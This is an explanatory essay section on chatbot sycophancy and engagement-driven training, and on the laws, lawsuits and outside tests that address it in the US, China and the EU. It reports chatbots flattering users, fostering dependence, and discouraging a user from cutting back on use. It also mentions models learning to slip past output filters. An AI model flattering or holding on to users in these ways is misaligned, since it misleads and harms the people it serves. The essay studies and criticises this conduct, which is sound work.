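Suppose a chatbot harms 1% of its users and a safer version would harm 0.5%, while a careless rival harms 3%. If a share x of users leaves because of the change, the proportion harmed across both groups is

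0.5% × (1 − x) + 3% × x

The overall share of users harmed stays below the original 1% as long as fewer than 20% leave. If the rival harmed only 1% of its users, the safer version would reduce overall harm no matter how many people left.

ChatGPT kept growing after OpenAI released the less sycophantic GPT-5, which suggests that a company can substantially reduce flattery without losing a fifth of its users. The evidence is imperfect, because OpenAI soon gave in to some of the complaints.

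In this example, a safer model would leave people better off even if OpenAI lost 5% of its users because of it, but investors might not accept the lost revenue. The objection is therefore stronger as a prediction that companies won't hold back alone than as an argument that they shouldn't.

OpenAI did hold back several times in 2026, but over a different kind of danger. In August it paused parts of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont reported that Altman had by then joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, so OpenAI had some reason to hope that its rivals would slow down too. Their call concerned autonomous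 systems that companies might fail to control, not chatbots that agree too readily. A company that gives up some user approval for the sake of honesty still does so alone, unless the law also binds its competitors.

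## What do laws and courts require?

A law could bind OpenAI's rivals as well as OpenAI, but it would have to intervene at the right stage. In the example of the weak business plan, a government could limit how much weight user approval gets in training, forbid the flattering answer, make the company disclose how it trains the chatbot, or let the user sue after the business fails. Most rules adopted so far cover chatbots' answers or what companies tell their users. They also focus on children and companion chatbots, whereas OpenAI released its April 2025 update to ChatGPT users in general.

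### A letter about thumbs-up clicks

On December 9, 2025, eight days after Altman asked his staff for "better use of user signals", 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to OpenAI and twelve other companies. The Attorneys General (2025) warned that giving human feedback too much influence, such as by rewarding thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, could make a model more sycophantic than its developer intended. They based this warning on OpenAI's post-mortem and on the study by Sharma and colleagues. The study's findings were more mixed than the attorneys general suggested, because its raters also favored truthful answers.

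The attorneys general asked companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", but they didn't explain what would count as separation. OpenAI could hand safety decisions to an executive with no revenue target and still choose between candidate models by how many users come back. The officials were more specific in asking companies to judge staff and leaders on safety as well as growth, and to publish the specific changes they make to training data, fine-tuning and tests after detecting sycophantic outputs. OpenAI's post-mortem would not have met the last request, because it never identified the "primary reward signal".

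Much of the list, including the wording about revenue, had appeared a month earlier in a brief that three former federal regulators wrote for Georgetown Law (2025). The attorneys general left out the brief's two proposals that deal most directly with what gets rewarded. One was to audit training data for "implicit or explicit rewards for agreement or flattery". The other was to make sure that executives' pay doesn't reward design choices that raise retention but reduce safety.

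The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025) gave companies until January 16, 2026 to commit to changes. But Gizmodo, a technology news site, pointed out that such letters have no legal force. Their main use is to show a judge later that a company had been warned. The attorneys general argued that existing laws on defective products, failure to warn and deceptive practices may already cover harmful flattery. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025) also blamed competition, describing an "arms race" to deploy profitable technology with little regard for the consequences.

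### What California took out

An early version of California's Senate Bill 243 would have regulated engagement directly. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it would have required operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to stop the chatbots from encouraging more "engagement, usage, or response rates" or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. It would also have required regular outside audits with a published summary. A coalition of trade groups, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill.

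The final law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), omits the engagement clause and the audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. From July 2027, they must report on those protocols every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue.

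The engagement clause would have been hard to apply, because almost any improvement to a chatbot encourages people to use it more. But if ChatGPT counted as a companion chatbot, the clause might have covered HH, the April 2025 candidate version that OpenAI's own testers found did too much to keep conversations going, while nothing in the final law would have covered it.

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires reminders that the chatbot isn't human and a response to signs of suicidal thinking. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* counts the two laws among the first of their kind and describes California's as focused on transparency and youth safety. Reminders may help someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, who believed a Meta character was a real woman, but they do little about flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues,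 a chatbot's endorsement swayed people even when they knew it came from an AI.

### New state rules on engagement

Washington and Oregon passed laws in 2026 that go further, and both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Washington's legislature requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a companion chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists examples such as imitating a romantic partner or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Oregon's law bars a chatbot from simulating emotional distress when a minor wants to end the conversation, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

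Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, describes this as an expansion into "engagement optimization and design". The duties still concern what the chatbot does, so a company could reward its model for return visits and comply by filtering out the forbidden messages. That may be difficult, because Williams and colleagues found that models can learn ways around a filter. A careful company might therefore comply by changing the reward, even though no state requires that.

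It is uncertain which chatbots the laws cover. Hunton, another law firm, notes that Washington excludes general virtual assistants, and MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* warns that both states struggle to define a companion chatbot. People use ChatGPT both for help with spreadsheets and to talk about a divorce. A company that wanted to stay outside the law would cite the spreadsheet work as evidence that its product is a general assistant.

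The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on September 11, 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. These questions address the motive for rewarding approval, which most state laws do not. But the commission was using its power to study an industry, so the inquiry does not itself require any company to change its training.

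### China's ban on designing for dependence

China has gone furthest in regulating companies' aims. Five agencies issued rules on human-like AI services in April 2026, and Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that they came into force on July 15. City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that Article 10 forbids providers to make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence.

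A growth target like Turley's 5% would probably not break that rule, since a company can gain daily users without making anyone dependent, but rewarding a model for users' attachment probably would. An inspector would have to see the company's targets and rewards to tell whether a model was trained for usefulness or for attachment, because either kind of training can bring people back.

Article 8 also bans pleasing users excessively, but sources differ on whether that alone is an offense. Economic Information Daily lists excessive catering, inducing dependence "or" undermining real relationships, as if each were an offense. In City-Yuwa's translation, a provider breaks the rule only if it caters to users excessively, induces dependence or addiction, and harms their relationships. The English summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*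 (2026) also joins the parts with "and". On that reading, a chatbot could praise every bad business plan without violating the ban, as long as it didn't harm users' relationships.

The rules also require a provider to have separate consent, or another legal basis, before it trains a model on sensitive personal information from users' conversations. Providers must assess safety before launch, after major technical changes, and once they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover training data, how long people use the service and how it handles crises, but reward signals are not on the list of required topics.

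The rules exempt question-answering services and work assistants that don't provide continuing emotional interaction, and the law firm Latham & Watkins thinks they are unlikely to apply to providers outside China. The maximum fine is also small, at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). OpenAI would earn that in a year from 125 subscribers paying $20 a month. An order to stop registering users or to close the service would do a company far more harm than the fine.

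In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, a Chinese comparison of American and Chinese approaches, 辛 (2026) argues that American law treats intimacy with an AI as an individual choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas China treats users as vulnerable and tries to shape the design. The contrast fits California's final law better than Washington's. China's rules also require training data to fit "socialist core values" and ban content that offends them. A regulator with the power to inspect the values trained into a chatbot can use that power to censor as well as to promote honesty.

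### The European Union asks what a model optimizes

Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document "what the model is designed to optimise for", along with their main design choices, and to give this documentation to regulators on request. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, so European officials could ask OpenAI what role users' clicks play in training ChatGPT. The public has no right to see the answer, and a company might reply in general terms, since the Act doesn't specifically require it to disclose the weight given to each reward signal.

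The Act's ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025, has a higher threshold. It applies to manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Because the ban covers effects as well as aims, it could apply to flattery that nobody intended. Proving that flattery changed a particular decision and caused significant harm would still be difficult.

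A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply, calls for developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation". The term mainly covers the strategic targeting of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It poorly describes a chatbot that separately tells a million people they are right about their quarrels, although the total effect may be large. The duty most visible to ordinary users is disclosure. From August 2, 2026, the Act requires chatbot providers to reveal that their product isn't human, as Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The European Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design, with the proposal scheduled in its work programme for the end of 2026.

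| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it mainly reaches | Does it touch rewards or engagement targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general's letter | A request without legal force | Training, management, disclosure | Yes |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Disclosure, suicide protocols, liability | No, lawmakers removed the clause |
| New York's companion law | In force | Disclosure, suicide protocols | No |
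| Washington and Oregon | In force from January 2027 | Behavior toward minors | Indirectly |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened in September 2025 | Information for the regulator | It asks about them |
| China's rules | In force since July 2026 | Service goals, behavior, data | Yes, if the goal is dependence |
| EU ban on manipulation | In force | Harmful techniques | Only through their effects |
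| EU documentation duty | In force for new models | What a model optimizes for | Yes, but only regulators can see it |

### What the lawsuits could establish

Plaintiffs have tried to challenge chatbots' training objectives through product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products. According to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, plaintiffs in several suits allege that chatbots encouraged suicide, fostered dependency or put engagement ahead of safety. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, alleging that it rushed testing and designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI disputes this. In its November 2025 answer, the company said Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

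Early rulings can also seem more decisive than they are. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI to go forward. The judge accepted that the app could count as a product, and declined at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot's design had contributed to the death of Garcia's son.

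To win, a plaintiff generally has to show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm. OpenAI's withdrawal of HH supports the argument that excessive flattery is a defect, and GPT-5 shows that a less flattering model was possible by August 2025, though not that it was possible in April. Causation is the hardest part to prove, because a jury would have to decide what a suffering person would have done after talking to a more honest chatbot, or to none.

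Lawsuits have an advantage over most of the statutes because plaintiffs can demand internal documents, such as the results of A/B tests, testers' objections and the rewards used to train a particular version. If Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources had not spoken to reporters, a court order might have been the only way to learn that HH won partly because users came back more often.

### Lessons from the social media verdicts

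In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over the design of their apps, in a case about a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. The plaintiff's lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling, because US law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post. A chatbot's maker has less of that protection, since its own model writes the answers. If a jury can find endless scrolling a harmful design choice, another could find the same of rewarding a chatbot in training for return visits.

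The comparison with social media has limits. A jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and plaintiffs don't have the long record of internal research on chatbots that they had on social media. Every user of a feed also gets the same scrolling mechanism, but a chatbot may flatter one user and correct the next, so a plaintiff would need evidence about the particular conversation and model version.

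Liability may also come too late to affect training. Suppose flattery brings in an extra $50 from each of 10 million subscribers, or $500 million in total, by making users emotionally reliant and less likely to cancel, as in the earlier example. A 5% chance of a settlement as large as Meta's $17 billion would cost $850 million on average, making flattery unprofitable. But if the company expects to pay ten years later and discounts money by 10% for each year of delay, that cost is worth only about $300 million today, and flattery is profitable again. All the numbers except the settlement are invented, to illustrate why a possible verdict a decade away may not deter executives under pressure this quarter.

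The threat of a lawsuit can discourage a company from looking for problems such as sycophancy, because a plaintiff's lawyer can later read the results to a jury. Courts can also blame a company for failing to test. But requiring companies to run and publish certain tests would be a more reliable remedy, because they couldn't gain an advantage by staying ignorant.

### Common Sense Media tests ChatGPT for Teens

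Outsiders can test a finished product without any legal powers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, promising stronger protections and a less friend-like manner. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October, is the most detailed recent outside test. It compares answers from before and after the launch across more than 4,000 prompts and rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

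Psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a referral to outside help.

| What the answers included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

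With 201 prompts, chance alone would rarely produce the fall in hotline referrals, but the three-point fall in the overall figure could easily be noise. Hotline referrals fell from 63% to 3% on depression but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. The clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT consistently refused romantic and sexual role-play. But it almost stopped asking follow-up questions, which had often checked whether the teenager was safe.

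The testers also set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, without triggering any parental alerts. OpenAI replied that accounts had to be linked for about three hours before alerts would work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer.

ChatGPT's friend-like manner had barely changed. Both before and after the launch, when a tester told ChatGPT that their friends thought they talked to it too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Oregon's ban on simulated distress would probably not cover such a mild remark. Even if Washington's law covers ChatGPT, it is debatable whether its rule on prolonging an emotional relationship would apply.

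The testers also found that during a conversation in which the supposed teenager had gone four days without sleep and was hearing voices, ChatGPT requested feedback on a new version, asking, "Which response do you prefer?" OpenAI can use teenagers' chats for training by default, though nobody outside the company knows what happened to that particular choice. Someone in a psychotic episode may well prefer the answer that treats the voices as real. OpenAI could leave such conversations out of its side-by-side comparisons and still run comparisons elsewhere.

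The state laws also leave room for dispute over whether an operator knew that a user was a minor. Testers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds talked about middle school for a week and told ChatGPT they were 13. Its answers acknowledged the age they gave, but it never switched them to the teen version. Washington's duties apply if an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, while Oregon's also apply if it has reason to believe so. In Washington, OpenAI could argue that the company doesn't know something just because its model wrote it, but that argument would be much weaker in Oregon.

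The test can't show that the teen version caused the changes, because OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between July and September. The testers worked only from the San Francisco area and didn't calculate how often their graders agreed. No test of this kind can show why hotline referrals fell. OpenAI may have trained for shorter answers, changed a prompt or responded to users who disliked the referrals. Common Sense Media asked OpenAI for access before release and for the results of its internal tests, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

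### What would an inspector need to see?

Suppose a regulator wanted to know whether OpenAI gave user approval more influence during the code red. The obvious request is for the reward weights, but weights alone can mislead. A signal's influence also depends on how much its scores differ between possible answers to the same prompt:

influence ≈ weight × typical difference in score

If quality has a weight of 0.7 and its scores typically differ by 0.1 between answers, its influence is 0.07. If approval has a weight of 0.3 and its scores differ by 0.5, its influence is 0.15, about twice as much. A company could truthfully disclose that it gave quality more than double the weight of approval, even though approval usually determined which answer scored higher.

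An inspector would therefore need sample scores as well as weights. The clearest evidence would come from repeating the last stage of training without the approval signal and comparing the two models, much as Han and colleagues did at Meta. This would be expensive for a large model, but testing a smaller copy might give a useful indication.

Even this would miss a company that used approval only to choose between finished models. The other documents an inspector needs are less technical.

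| Evidence | What it could settle | Who can demand it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights and sample scores | Whether approval gained influence in training | Plaintiffs; EU regulators, at least in part |
| Test results for all candidates, including rejected ones | Whether retention decided the release | Plaintiffs |
| Dated system prompts | Whether the manner changed without new training | Plaintiffs |
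| Growth targets and criteria for pay | What managers asked staff to achieve | Plaintiffs; the Federal Trade Commission |
| Approvals and recorded objections | Whether leaders overruled their testers | Plaintiffs |

Plaintiffs appear in every row of the table, but they can obtain documents only if their case survives dismissal, and only documents relevant to it. Former regulators at Georgetown Law want auditors and researchers, without waiting for a death, to ask companies many of the same questions, such as how often safety reviews override commercial priorities and who signed off on the latest release. They also ask what percentage of training data rewards agreement or flattery. That figure is less useful than it looks, because a small share of the data can have a large influence if the reward attached to it is strong.

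### Trade secrets and vague words

Companies can object that disclosure would reveal their methods to competitors. This objection is strongest for reward models and the data behind them, which are expensive to build and easy to reuse. It is much weaker for simply stating which user signals a company uses, and whether it uses them in rewards, in choosing which version to release or only for monitoring. OpenAI has already said that it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and xAI has named the broad sources of its rewards. Companies can give more sensitive material to an inspector in confidence, as European law provides, or to the parties in a lawsuit under a judge's protective order.

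The drawback of confidentiality is that the public has to trust the inspector. Publishing a short finding could reduce this problem, for example that user approval gained influence between two named versions of ChatGPT, without disclosing the weights.

Vagueness is a more serious problem. The attorneys general define a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead, and they include anything anthropomorphic. That definition covers a wrong date for a battle and a polite phrase such as "I'm glad that helped". They also ask companies to notify users who saw potentially harmful outputs of this kind, which could mean a great many warnings. China bans catering to users "excessively", which leaves officials to decide when kindness becomes flattery. Companies that can't tell what is allowed may make their chatbots cold or quick to refuse, which can also harm people.

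Lawmakers could define part of the problem with a measurable test. An inspector can ask a model factual questions with and without a hint at a wrong answer, as Sharma and colleagues did, and count how often its answer changes to match the hint. If the rate rose from 6% to 9% between two versions, about 1,200 questions for each would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. The inspector wouldn't need access to trade secrets and could keep the questions private so that companies couldn't train on them. The test wouldn't work for one-sided accounts of a quarrel, where nobody knows the right answer.

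Inspections may also come too late. Officials in China's provinces review providers' safety assessments once a year, and California will collect its reports annually. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after Altman's memo and ended the code red about three months later, so a yearly inspection could easily have begun after the models had been replaced. China does require a new assessment when new technology significantly changes a service, but a company could argue that moving one reward weight from 0.3 to 0.55 is neither new technology nor a significant change. A rule meant for emergencies would have to make the company record such a change the same day and keep a copy of the model so that an inspector can test it later.
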